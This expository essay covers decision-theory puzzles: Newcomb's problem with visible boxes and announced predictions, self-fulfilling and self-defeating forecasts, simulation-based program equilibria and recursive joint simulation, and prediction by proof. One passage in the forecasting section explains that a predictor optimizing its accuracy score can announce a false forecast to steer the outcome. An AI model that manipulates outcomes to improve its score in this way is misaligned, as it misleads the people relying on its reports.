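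Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota noticed that a visible prediction can also give the chooser valuable information. Suppose the chooser has until evening to decide, and resolves to take one box only if the S&P 500 share index rises that day. A full box in the morning then reveals that the index will rise, so the chooser can buy options and profit. Omega still needs only one simulation, but that simulation must include the stock market as well as the chooser.

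### Which display should Omega simulate?

A chooser who can see inside the large box can decide in advance what to do if it is full and what to do if it is empty. Dawn Drescher distinguishes four policies. One-boxers always take one box and two-boxers always take both. Conformists take one box if the large one is full and both if it is empty, while rebels do the reverse.

Omega could simulate the chooser in front of an empty box instead of a full one, and fill the real box if the simulated chooser takes only the empty one. It could also toss a fair coin to decide which display to simulate. Each of these procedures takes one simulation, but the payoffs differ:

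| Policy | Omega simulates a full box | Omega simulates an empty box | Omega tosses a coin | Displays that match the real choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | full |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | empty |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 | full or empty |
| Rebel | $0 | $1,001,000 | $500,500 | neither |

The rebel's policy is the worst if Omega simulates a full box and the best if it simulates an empty one. So UDT's recommendation depends on which display Omega simulates, even though each procedure is finite and gives every chooser a definite payoff.

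Gary Drescher's book also has a version with two simulations and a random event. He argues that it can be rational to leave the $1,000 behind even when the large box is visibly empty, because that policy would have brought a larger reward if the random event had turned out differently. In the coin column, for example, someone who takes only the large box when it is full averages $1,000,000 if they also take only that box when it is empty, but $500,500 if they take both when it is empty. As in counterfactual mugging, the argument uses the probabilities from before the coin toss, although the chooser may have since learned how the coin landed.

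The last column of the table uses a stricter rule, under which the box must be full exactly when the real chooser takes only that box. Omega can identify a deterministic chooser's policy with two simulations, one for each display. It could also stop after the first simulation if the choice matches the display. The order in which Omega tries the displays doesn't change the result for one-boxers or two-boxers, but a conformist gets $1,000,000 if Omega starts with a full box and $1,000 if it starts with an empty one.

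In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe this as a way for a predictor to control an agent. When more than one prediction would come true if revealed, the predictor can determine what the agent does by choosing which one to reveal. They add that the agent chooses its pattern of responses in the first place. If a conformist becomes a one-boxer, the full box is the only accurate display Omega can show.

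No arrangement satisfies the stricter rule for a rebel. Dawn Drescher suggests that Omega could leave both boxes empty for rebels, which would discourage people from being rebels. Omega would then have a defined action for rebels, but it would no longer make a prediction for everyone.

### A visible box and a digit of pi

Gary Drescher's post was mainly about a variant that causes trouble for TDT. In this variant, Omega fills the large box if exactly one of two statements is true: that the simulated chooser takes one box, and that a certain digit of pi, which the chooser doesn't know, has a certain value.

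Suppose the chooser gives the digit a one-in-ten chance of having that value. If the chooser's policy is to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty, the box is full with probability 90% and the chooser earns $900,100 on average. If the policy is always to take both, the box is full with probability 10% and the average is $101,000. UDT recommends the first policy.

A TDT agent that sees a full box can infer that exactly one of the two facts is true. If it then imagines taking both boxes, it may conclude that the digit of pi would have had the other value, since the box is visibly full. Its choice would seem to control the digit but not whether the box is full, so it would take both boxes.

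Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished. He tentatively proposed treating the full box as a physical effect of the simulated choice and the digit, so that when the agent imagines choosing differently, it holds the digit fixed and lets the contents of the box change. The mistake arises from what the agent sees and infers, so it would remain however many simulations Omega ran.

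### Red or green

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky gave an example that he thought had no solution and shouldn't have one. Omega asks the chooser to pick red or green and shoots anyone who picks the wrong colour. It adds that a simulation of the chooser was also told all this, picked the wrong colour and got shot. Whichever colour the chooser settles on, the announcement implies that the other would have been better.

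A commenter replied that the chooser's prospects depend on what the simulated chooser heard. If it heard the same announcement, and Omega is truthful to simulations, the regress from Problem 1 returns. An endless chain of simulations could make the announcement true at every level. For example, green could be the right colour while every simulated chooser picks red. But a deterministic real chooser who hears the same announcement would also pick red, and so would not survive.

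If the simulated chooser heard no such announcement, the problem is easy. The real chooser works out which colour they would have picked without the announcement and picks the other. One simulation is enough and nobody hears anything false, but the simulated chooser lacks the information that Yudkowsky's version gives it.

Omega could instead deceive the simulated chooser by making the announcement without running an earlier simulation. The commenter pointed out that the simulated chooser might then pick the right colour, in which case Omega couldn't truthfully tell the real chooser that the simulation picked wrongly.

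Yudkowsky's solution to Omega's difficulty was to have Omega first simulate the chooser's response to the announcement. If the simulated chooser picks the wrong colour, Omega makes the announcement to the real chooser, and otherwise it says nothing. Omega is then always truthful to the real chooser, though it may never make the announcement.

Yudkowsky thought that this was beyond TDT and perhaps UDT, because the best response to silence depends on how the chooser would have responded to the announcement. Another commenter wrote the game as a short program and showed that UDT can handle it. The four deterministic policies have these results:

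| Choice on hearing the announcement | Choice on hearing nothing | If green is right | If red is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | green | lives | dies |
| red | red | dies | lives |
| green | red | dies | dies |
| red | green | dies | dies |

If the two colours are equally likely to be right, UDT recommends choosing the same colour in both situations, which gives a 50% chance of survival. The commenter who raised the three cases thought TDT could achieve this too. Silence means the simulated chooser picked the right colour, so the real chooser only has to work out which colour that was.

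A chooser with a source of randomness that Omega can't predict or copy can do slightly better. The best policy is to pick green with probability 3/4 after hearing the announcement and always pick green after hearing nothing. The chance of survival is then 93.75% if green is right and 18.75% if red is right, an average of 56.25%.

In a harsher version from the comments, Omega simulates the chooser's response to the announcement and declares whichever colour the chooser picks to be wrong, so no colour is right beforehand. Every deterministic chooser who hears the announcement dies. UDT can still evaluate the policies, but they are all equally bad.

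In this version, the chooser would die even without a regress or a lie. Omega could say, "Either I have simulated you and declared the simulation's choice wrong, or you are the simulation and I will declare your choice wrong." This is true whether the listener is the real chooser or the simulation, and it requires only one simulation. The real chooser still dies, because both hear the same words and give the same answer. A chooser with unpredictable random numbers could survive half the time by using them to pick a colour.

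### Announcements that stay true

To announce a choice truthfully, Omega must find a prediction that stays correct after the chooser hears it. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an Alignment Forum discussion, calls a prediction a fixed point if it matches what the predictor believes about the world after making it.

If a predictor reveals its prediction to the chooser, there may be no accurate prediction it can make. Demski and Garrabrant consider a person who does the opposite of whatever they are told they will do. A predictor of this person either isn't accurate or doesn't share its prediction. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to drawing a map of a road under construction when the builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else.

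The chooser doesn't need free will or much intelligence to defy a prediction it has been shown. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* describes a machine that outputs 0 if its input is a prediction that it will output 1, and vice versa. Such a machine can be fully deterministic.

Omega can learn everything relevant about a deterministic contrary chooser in Newcomb's problem from two simulations. If Omega announces that the chooser will take one box, the chooser takes both, and if it announces that the chooser will take both, the chooser takes one. Infinitely many further simulations would only repeat these results.

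Omega can still predict a contrary chooser if it doesn't reveal the prediction. It can also truthfully say, "If I told you that you would take one box, you would take both", as long as it doesn't then make that prediction. Drescher's rule works for a similar reason.

A predictor can also announce how two choices are related. Yudkowsky imagines Omega telling someone that they will make the same choice as Agent X in the prisoner's dilemma, where Agent X is just a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Cooperating would make the announcement false without changing what is on the paper, so Omega can truthfully make it only to people who defect on hearing it. Commenters disagreed about whether someone who hears it should therefore cooperate. One thought they should, because the situation would then never arise for a real chooser.

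### When a truthful prediction must exist

Omega can still predict a contrary chooser correctly if it announces a probability. Suppose Omega says that the chooser will take one box with probability P, and the chooser reacts by taking one box with probability R(P). The announcement is true if R(P) = P. If the contrary chooser's reaction is R(P) = 1 − P, Omega can truthfully announce 50%.

Some P with R(P) = P exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so R(P) can't be below P at P = 0 or above P at P = 1, and the two must be equal somewhere in that range. But if the chooser takes one box for certain when P is below 50% and both for certain otherwise, R jumps from 1 to 0 without ever equalling P, so Omega can't make a truthful announcement.

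Economists used a more general version of this argument in the 1950s to answer the claim that public predictions about society must defeat themselves. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani studied published price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election polls. Both relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as Palacio-Vera explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023). If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast and stays within fixed bounds, at least one forecast will be correct after people react to it.

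Finding that forecast is harder than proving that it exists. Forecasters need to know how people will react to the forecast, including how much they will believe it, because the correct forecast generally depends on how much they believe it. A predictor that learned R(P) from finitely many simulations would also have only an estimate of it.

Simon's argument also attracted objections, and *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) offered a refutation. One critic objected to Simon's use of continuous variables. The objection has some force, because votes come in whole numbers. Suppose a candidate gets 50 votes if the forecast is 49 or fewer, and 49 votes if it is 50 or more. Then no whole-number forecast is correct. But if raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than one, some forecast will be wrong by at most one vote, which may be close enough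 for a pollster but not for a predictor that has to be exactly right.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in markets with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it is based on only a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera contrasts "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, with "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect traffic are hermits, and depositors who join a bank run are trackers. If trackers fully believe a public forecast, their belief can make it come true, even if no correct private forecast was possible.

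A predictor that optimizes only its accuracy score may announce a false forecast even when a truthful one is available. Suppose an event's probability is 0.2 + 0.6P after a forecast of P, and the predictor's penalty is the square of the difference between P and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% is exactly right and has an average penalty of 0.25. A forecast of 100% raises the true probability to only 80%, but its average penalty is lower, at 0.20. A commenter on the Alignment Forum discussion explained that a predictor can improve its score by making the outcome more predictable as well as by being more accurate.

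### Choosers who work out the prediction for themselves

Keeping a prediction secret may not be enough if the chooser can work it out. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behaviour*, Scriven (1965) imagined a chooser who mainly wants to be unpredictable. If this chooser has the predictor's information and can repeat its calculation, they can work out the prediction and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that such behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even if fully determined.

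In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson (1966) replied that Scriven assumes the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the chooser will do, which includes the chooser's attempt to repeat the predictor's calculation. However much calculation one side does, the other might be able to finish if it has enough capacity, but it doesn't follow that some pair of amounts lets both finish.

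This reply doesn't solve the problem of the contrary chooser when Omega announces its prediction, because the chooser then doesn't need to calculate it. It does show why a secret prediction can be correct even about someone who would defy a public one.

### What to do on seeing the impossible

A perfect predictor that reveals its prediction seems to make some observations impossible. A similar difficulty arises in Parfit's hitchhiker, where someone is dying in a desert and a driver will take them to town only if the driver predicts that they will pay $100 on arrival. *Perfect Predictor* asks what a driver who is a perfect predictor would predict about someone who never pays. Such a person never reaches town, so supposing that they are in town produces a contradiction.

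One response to this problem, which Chris Leong discusses in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, is to let the driver make rare mistakes. Suppose the driver draws a number from 1 to 10,000, always gives a lift if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Someone who never pays can then reach town, so their choice there is well defined. In Leong's figures, being left in the desert costs 1,000,000 and paying costs 50. Never paying therefore costs 999,900 on average, so always paying is still much better. But Leong objects that agents may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from one that makes rare mistakes.

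Leong's own solution distinguishes situations from inputs. A decision procedure can receive the observations "I was in the desert" and "I am now in town" and return an answer, even if no real agent with that procedure could make those observations, and the driver predicts that answer. On this view, asking what an agent would do in an impossible situation is meaningless, but we can still ask what it would do "given an impossible input". Leong later realised that UDT already works much like this, because its policies assign an act to every input.

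A commenter objected that there was no mystery to solve, because a predictor can simulate a two-boxer in front of a full box and see them take both. The commenter wrote a short program to demonstrate this. Leong replied that this changes the usual statement of the problem, in which the real chooser sees the full box. Taken literally, that statement implies that the chooser will take one box if the predictor is perfect, so there is nothing left to decide. The two then agreed that Leong was trying to justify a method that others already used.

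With Drescher's rule, the simulated chooser can see something that the real chooser never could. A real two-boxer never sees a full box, because Omega leaves the box empty after the simulated two-boxer sees a full one and takes both boxes. By contrast, a one-boxer's policy for an empty box doesn't affect the payoff, because neither the simulated nor the real one-boxer sees an empty box.

A commenter on *"Fake Options" in Newcomb's Problem* recommended taking only the large box even if it is visibly empty, and added that people who can manage this never have to do it. Another replied that people should change their behaviour in response to new evidence, and that taking only the empty box would contradict the assumption that Omega is never wrong. Having the policy is consistent with that assumption, but a real chooser who has it will never see the large box empty.

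Whether the policy is good depends on Omega's procedure. If Omega might simulate an empty box, being willing to take it can bring the real chooser the million. If Omega only ever simulates a full box, this willingness gains nothing, and it costs the chooser $1,000 if Omega leaves the real box empty by mistake.

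## Two agents that simulate each other

In Newcomb's problem, only the predictor simulates the other agent. If two agents each choose by simulating the other, a regress arises even though neither has announced anything. Yudkowsky's post *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) describes a similar difficulty for two agents who reason about each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Each wants to cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on its own, so each has to predict how the other will respond to a prediction of its own response, and so on. Agents in symmetrical positions can end this regress by expecting each other to reach the same conclusion. Yudkowsky knew of no general method for agents in different positions.

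The loop is easiest to see with computer programs. Suppose two people play a prisoner's dilemma once, each by submitting a program. Each program receives the text of the other and can run it before choosing. A player's payoffs are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own. His example for this game is a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Two people who submit it each get 3, but if one of the programs has an extra space, both defect. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that responds to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written.

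### A loop and a coin toss

The obvious way to respond to an opponent's behaviour is to run the opponent and copy it:

```
def copycat(opponent):
    return opponent(copycat)
```

`copycat` works against a program that always cooperates or always defects, and it needs only one simulation. It also works if one player submits it openly before the other has chosen a program, because the other player then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. But if both players submit it, each call starts another and none returns. As in the endless chain of Problem 1, the rule "do what the simulated opponent does" is consistent both with everyone cooperating and with everyone defecting.

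Oesterheld's repair is to cooperate outright with a small probability e:

```
def grounded(opponent):
    if random() < e:
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(grounded)
```

Here `random()` returns a number between 0 and 1. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with the simulated choice in place of the opponent's previous move.

If both players submit `grounded`, each call ends the chain with probability e, whatever happened before. The chance that the chain continues beyond n calls is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so with probability one some call cooperates outright. Each earlier call then copies the answer of the call it started, back to the player's own program, so both players cooperate. The chain has exactly n calls with probability e(1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹, so its average length is 1/e calls.

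When e is 0.05, a chain averages 20 calls, of which 19 are simulations. Each player's program produces its own chain, so the game takes 40 calls on average. Chain length has no upper limit, but only about 0.6% of chains are longer than 100 calls. The two players can use different values of e, and one can set it to zero, because the other's random stops are enough to end the loop.

A similar coin toss gives another finite version of Problem 1. Omega could say this to every agent, real or simulated:

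> Before filling the boxes, I tossed a biased coin to decide whether to simulate this problem with a TDT agent, with a 95% chance that I would. If I ran the simulation, I put $1,000,000 in box B if the agent took only B, and left B empty otherwise. If I didn't run it, I put $1,000,000 in B.

Everyone hears the same words, and nobody hears anything false. Omega runs 19 simulations on average. TDT and CDT agents in the room choose and earn the same as before, but the payoff changes for a policy that TDT rejects. If TDT agents took both boxes, B would be full only when Omega skipped the simulation, so they would average $51,000 instead of the $1,000 they would get in the endless chain. This average approaches $1,000 as the chance of skipping approaches zero.

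### When does defecting pay?

Against an opponent that always defects, `grounded` cooperates with probability e. Its average payoff is 1 − e, and the opponent's is 1 + 4e. When e is 0.05, `grounded` averages 0.95 and the opponent averages 1.20. Halving e halves the loss against such opponents but doubles the average number of calls when two copies of `grounded` meet.

For a pair of `grounded` programs to be an equilibrium, no other program may earn more than 3 against `grounded`. Suppose an opponent defects with probability d. It receives the same input in the simulation and in the real game, so it can't reserve its defections for the real game. `grounded` therefore defects in return with probability (1 − e)d, and the opponent averages

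3 + 2d − 3(1 − e)d − (1 − e)d².

If d is very small, the last term hardly matters. The opponent gains 2 whenever it defects and loses 3 whenever `grounded` defects, so occasional defection doesn't raise its average payoff if 3(1 − e) is at least 2, or e is at most 1/3. Constant defection averages 1 + 4e, which exceeds the 3 from constant cooperation only when e is above 1/2. With e at 0.4, for example, an opponent that defects a sixth of the time averages about 3.02, while one that always defects averages 2.6. The condition for equilibrium is therefore that e is at most 1/3, and at that limit a chain averages only three calls.

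*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3. It sets the payoff for defecting against a cooperator at 4 instead of 5, so defecting gains 1 whatever the opponent does. Occasional and constant defection therefore become profitable at the same value of e.

`grounded` also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 5. Daniel Filan found this disappointing in his interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Oesterheld replied that a strategic player might have a reason to submit such a program. The player could choose at random from a hierarchy in which level 0 always cooperates, level 1 cooperates only with programs that cooperate with level 0, level 2 only with programs that cooperate with level 1, and so on. A program facing level 0 might then be inside a simulation run by level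 1.

Suppose the player chooses level n with probability e(1 − e)ⁿ, where e is 0.05. An opponent that defects only against level 0 has a 5% chance of gaining 2 and a 4.75% chance of losing 3, which happens when it cooperates with a level 1 program that defects. Its average gain of 0.1 is smaller than its average loss of 0.1425. Defecting against a single level is profitable only when e is above 1/3. The limit is the same for `grounded` because the only difference is that here the player makes the random choice of depth before submitting the program.

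This also shows why the depth has to be random. If the player always submitted level 7, the opponent could cooperate with level 6, defect against level 7, and collect 5. Submitting level 700 instead would not help, because the opponent could still tell the simulation from the real game.

When e is small, the programs make many calls that only pass an answer back. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a clever compiler could recognise two `grounded` programs and draw the length of the chain at random without making the calls. It might also determine that the answer will be "cooperate" at any length. An analysis of the code could therefore replace the calls.

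### Three players and a shared list of random numbers

If there are three players, each program may need to simulate both of the others. A call that doesn't stop then starts two more, and the calls can multiply faster than they end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that the repaired program may then run forever. The probability h that a call eventually finishes satisfies

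h = e + (1 − e)h²,

because the call either stops at once or needs both of its simulations to finish. For e below 1/2, the relevant solution is h = e/(1 − e). With e at 0.05, only 5.3% of calls ever finish. Raising e to 1/2 would make the calls finish with probability one, but the programs would then ignore their opponents half the time.

Their solution is to give every program the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below e. If there are none, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players, including itself, and gives each simulation the list with one or more numbers removed from the start. Every simulation is therefore closer to the end of the list than the program that started it, and the simulations reach the end together.

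The programs now halt with probability one, but their average running time can still be infinite. If ten numbers come before the first one below e, a program in a three-player game makes 4¹⁰ calls, or about a million, counting its own run. Nearly all are repeats, because three programs and ten positions in the list allow only 30 different simulations. If the programs store the results, the average running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/e.

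If programs share random numbers, they can simulate each other to reach essentially every outcome that Tennenholtz's method of comparing texts can reach. They can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the players could jointly produce, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit them to as punishment. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

Cooper and colleagues found that some of these outcomes can't be reached without shared random numbers. In their example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get ten each if all cooperate. If only one defects, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets nine whatever the third pirate does, but one lawyer is not enough to stop a pirate who defects.

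Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. It can do so in a way that each of the other two programs detects with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. Both hire lawyers with probability 9/16, and the first pirate then gets 9. Otherwise it gets 14 for defecting or 10 for cooperating, an average of 13. Its overall average is 9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75, which is more than an honest share. If the others respond by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, the first pirate still averages about 10.66.

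With a shared list, the other two programs would simulate the same events, so either both would hire lawyers or neither would. With separate lists, programs that learn about each other only through simulation provably cannot keep all three pirates cooperating, provided that the programs don't punish opponents by running forever.

In another of their examples, a fixed number of simulations is enough. A sender has $3, which she can keep or send to a trustee. If she sends it, the money doubles to $6, and the trustee either returns $4 or keeps everything. The trustee's program doesn't simulate anyone, so the sender's program can run it any number of times without starting a loop.

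If the sender's program runs one simulation and sends the money when the simulated trustee is fair, the trustee's best policy is to keep everything with probability 1/4, which earns it an average of $2.25. If the program runs two simulations and sends the money only when the trustee is fair in both, keeping everything with probability q earns the trustee an average of (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) dollars, which is highest at q = 0. The trustee then always returns $4 and keeps $2.

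### Watching a simulation together

With Oesterheld's program, each player's simulation of the other is private. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) instead consider two agents who watch the same simulation of themselves playing the game, then choose. The agents are programs that can't tell whether they are in a simulation or in reality. Both real and simulated agents care only about the payoffs in the real game.

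Showing the agents a single ordinary simulation doesn't lead them to cooperate. Agents who have watched one know that they are real, so nobody will respond to their choice, and they defect. The simulated agents may have cooperated, but that doesn't change the real agents' incentives.

The authors therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, which contains a further one, and so on. To prevent an endless series, the device refuses some requests at random. If p is the probability that it runs the next simulation, a short program describes the whole set-up:

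```
def play(agent1, agent2, p):
    seen = play(agent1, agent2, p) if random() < p else []
    return seen + [(agent1(seen), agent2(seen))]
```

The second line determines whether to run a simulation of the whole interaction. The third line gives the agents the list of earlier choices and adds their new choices to it, so the list starts with the deepest simulation and ends with the real choice. The average number of simulations is p/(1 − p), so a device that refuses 1% of requests runs 99 on average.

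### Why this is a repeated game

The paper proves that this set-up is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated version of the same game, meaning that any pair of strategies yields the same average payoffs in both. The deepest simulated agents have seen nothing, like players in the first round of a repeated game. The agents one level up have seen one pair of choices, like players in the second round. The real agents play the last round, though they don't know it is the last.

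For a given pair of strategies, let uₖ be a player's average payoff if the real choice comes after k simulations. There are exactly k simulations with probability (1 − p)pᵏ, so the player's overall average is

(1 − p)(u₀ + pu₁ + p²u₂ + …).

Now suppose the players repeat the game, receive a payoff in every round, and after each round have a probability p of playing another. Round k + 1 takes place with probability pᵏ, so the average total payoff is u₀ + pu₁ + p²u₂ + …, which is the same as before apart from the constant factor 1 − p. An endless game in which each round counts p times as much as the one before has the same sum. A constant factor doesn't affect which strategy is best, so all three games have the same equilibria.

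The joint simulation and the repeated game are equivalent in their average payoffs. A player receives a single payoff of 0, 1, 3 or 5 in the joint simulation, but payoffs add up in a repeated game, so a player who cares about risk might value the two differently.

The folk theorem for repeated games also carries over, including its less attractive consequences. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so are unfair arrangements. In one of these, the first agent defects whenever the number of simulations they have seen is divisible by ten, and the second agent tolerates it. With p = 0.99, the first agent then averages about 3.21 and the second about 2.69. The second agent accepts this because the alternative, mutual defection, would give it only 1.

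### What an agent should believe about its level

An agent that has seen k simulations doesn't know how many levels are above it. It is real if the device stopped after k simulations, which has probability 1 − p. More generally, it is n levels below reality with probability pⁿ(1 − p), whatever k is. A repeated game with random length has the same probability of lasting exactly n more rounds, so the two situations also look the same to the agents in them.

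Thirding and the usual form of halfing agree on these figures because at most one pair of agents sees exactly k simulations. They give different answers when an agent may face the same choice more than once with the same information. A less common form of halfing gives different figures here, but Kovarik and colleagues point out that it gives odd results even in ordinary repeated games. If a coin toss determines whether a game has one round or two, a player using this form in the first round would put the chance of a second at only 1/3.

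The device's random refusals provide the credences that were missing in the endless chain of nested Newcomb problems. These credences are appropriate only if the agents can't tell a simulation from reality. This is easy to arrange in the paper's example, where Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity if the other does. They each give a trusted third party a program that reads a list of earlier donations and outputs an amount. The third party runs the recursive simulation and donates the final amounts. The programs receive only numbers, which don't reveal whether a donation is real. If the programs had to make the payments through online bank accounts, the third party would need a convincing replica of the banking system.

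### How likely must another simulation be?

The agents can sustain cooperation with grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. In the joint simulation, an agent using this strategy defects if it has seen any agent defect, and otherwise cooperates.

Suppose both agents use this strategy and an agent that has seen only cooperation considers defecting. If it is real, it gets 5 instead of 3. If it is simulated, every pair above it will see the defection and defect too, so the real payoff will be 1. Defecting therefore has an expected payoff of

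5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p,

which is no more than 3 when p is at least 1/2.

| Probability p of another simulation | Average number of simulations | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 3 | 4.00 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 3 | 1.04 |

No other strategy can sustain constant mutual cooperation at a lower p, because an agent that always defects gets at least 1 whatever its opponent does. At the threshold, the device runs only one simulation on average. When p is between 1/4 and 1/2, agents can still do better than mutual defection by taking turns to defect. If p is 0.4, one agent averages about 3.57 and the other about 1.43.

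Tit for tat requires a higher probability p of another simulation than grim trigger does. An agent that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 if it is real, with probability 1 − p, and loses 3 if it is a simulation one level down, with probability p(1 − p). Defecting once is therefore unprofitable only if p is at least 2/3. Oesterheld's program runs another simulation with probability 1 − e, so the condition that e is at most 1/3 is equivalent. His program has access only to its opponent's latest simulated choice and responds as tit for tat would. Agents with access to the whole history can threaten harsher punishment, so they need fewer simulations.

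### A known maximum depth

Computing power is limited, so one might stop the device after a fixed number of simulations. If the agents know this limit, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is no longer an equilibrium.

Suppose p is 0.8 and the device never runs more than four simulations. The real agents will have seen 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 simulations with probabilities of 20%, 16%, 12.8%, 10.24% and 40.96%. (Kovarik and colleagues use the same example but mistakenly give the probabilities for a maximum of three.) Agents who have seen four know that they are real, so they defect. Agents who have seen three know that if there is a pair above them, it will defect whatever they do. Their choice matters only if they are real, so they defect too. By the same reasoning, agents who have seen two, one or none also defect.

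This is backward induction, which also rules out cooperation when people know they will play a prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times. If the device always runs simulations up to the limit, the result follows even more directly, because the real agents know they are real and the simulated agents' choices have no effect on what the real ones should do.

Raising the limit doesn't change this result. With p at 0.8 and a limit of 100, the device would reach the limit about once in five billion games, so in practice it behaves like a device without a limit. Two agents using grim trigger get 3 with either device, but their cooperation is an equilibrium only without a limit, because with one an agent could gain by defecting after 100 simulations.

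The average gain from this is less than a billionth of a point. An agent that ignored such small differences could keep cooperating, so the two devices lead to very different results only for agents who pursue every advantage and expect others to do the same. A finite version can therefore match the payoffs of every strategy almost exactly and still have different equilibria.

Some uncertainty about when the simulations will stop can preserve cooperation, even if p isn't constant. One example is a worker who has to pull a lever for each simulation and eventually loses patience. Grim trigger sustains cooperation if, however many times the worker has pulled the lever, the chance of another pull is at least 1/2. In games with more than one equilibrium, cooperation may be possible even with a known limit, because agents who know that they are real can choose which equilibrium to play based on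 the simulations.

A fixed number of simulations can also work in the prisoner's dilemma if the device doesn't reveal the agents' level. Suppose it always runs exactly one simulation and truthfully tells each agent only whether any simulated agent has already defected. The simulated agents hear "no" because there was no earlier simulation. If they cooperate, the real agents also hear "no", so an agent that hears "no" can't tell whether it is real.

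If one agent cooperates on hearing "no" and defects on hearing "yes", an opponent that defects with probability d on hearing "no" gets an average payoff of at most 3 − 2d², so always cooperating is best. This version uses one simulation, as does the version where real agents watched a simulation and defected. A CDT agent with a credence of 1/2 in being simulated would be indifferent, since defecting gains 2 if it is real and loses 2 if it is simulated. If the device always runs two simulations and the agent's credence in being simulated is 2/3, CDT recommends cooperating.

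## Predicting by proof or by fixed point instead of simulation

A predictor that has the chooser's source code may be able to work out the choice without running the code. For example, if a program spends a billion steps on something irrelevant and then returns 1 whatever the result, a reader can see that it will return 1 without running it. So in the three-line program for Newcomb's problem, the predictor could search for a proof that the chooser returns 1 instead of calling the chooser.

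### Proofs and runs

A proof here is a finite text in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, where every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. A computer can check whether a text is a proof, and it can eventually find any proof by going through all possible texts in order of length.

A complete record of a program's run can serve as a proof of its output, because each step follows from the one before. So if a deterministic chooser gives an answer, a search for proofs will eventually find it. The search may be faster than running the chooser if a short proof skips most of the steps, but it can also be much slower. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* suggested that a chooser could hide its decision procedure with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. Omega would learn little from reading such a program, but could still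 run it and see which boxes it takes.

Proof offers another way out of the regress in Problem 1. Suppose Omega tells the person in the room:

> I have proved what a TDT agent does on hearing these words. If I proved that it takes only box B, I put $1,000,000 in B. If I proved that it takes both boxes, I left B empty.

Only the person in the room hears this announcement, so it doesn't also have to be true for a simulated agent. Omega has truthfully reported a past event about this very problem without running any simulations. The choices and payoffs are the same as in the version with one simulation.

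### Problem 1 when the chooser also searches for proofs

A TDT agent might also decide by searching for proofs about Omega, so that each is searching for proofs about the other. This doesn't have to cause a loop. Suppose the agent takes only B as soon as it finds a proof that doing so pays $1,000,000, and Omega fills B as soon as it finds a proof that the agent takes only B.

1. If the agent takes only B, it does so after finitely many steps of searching.
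2. The record of those steps is a proof that the agent takes only B.
3. Omega's search therefore finds such a proof, and Omega fills B.

These steps prove that taking only B pays $1,000,000, without assuming that the agent takes only B. The agent finds this proof and takes only B. Omega then finds its own proof and fills the box, so both searches end.

One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* described the whole of Problem 1 with two functions, which could look like this:

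```
def tdt_utility():
    box_b = 1000000 if tdt(tdt_utility) == 1 else 0
    return box_b + (1000 if tdt(tdt_utility) == 2 else 0)

def your_utility():
    box_b = 1000000 if tdt(tdt_utility) == 1 else 0
    return box_b + (1000 if you(your_utility) == 2 else 0)
```

Here `tdt` and `you` each receive the source code of a function and try to maximize its result. The function given to `tdt` returns the payoff when a TDT agent is in the room, and the one given to `you` returns the payoff for anyone else. The commenter said that `tdt` could be any formal version of UDT that searches for proofs, and that all of them would return 1.

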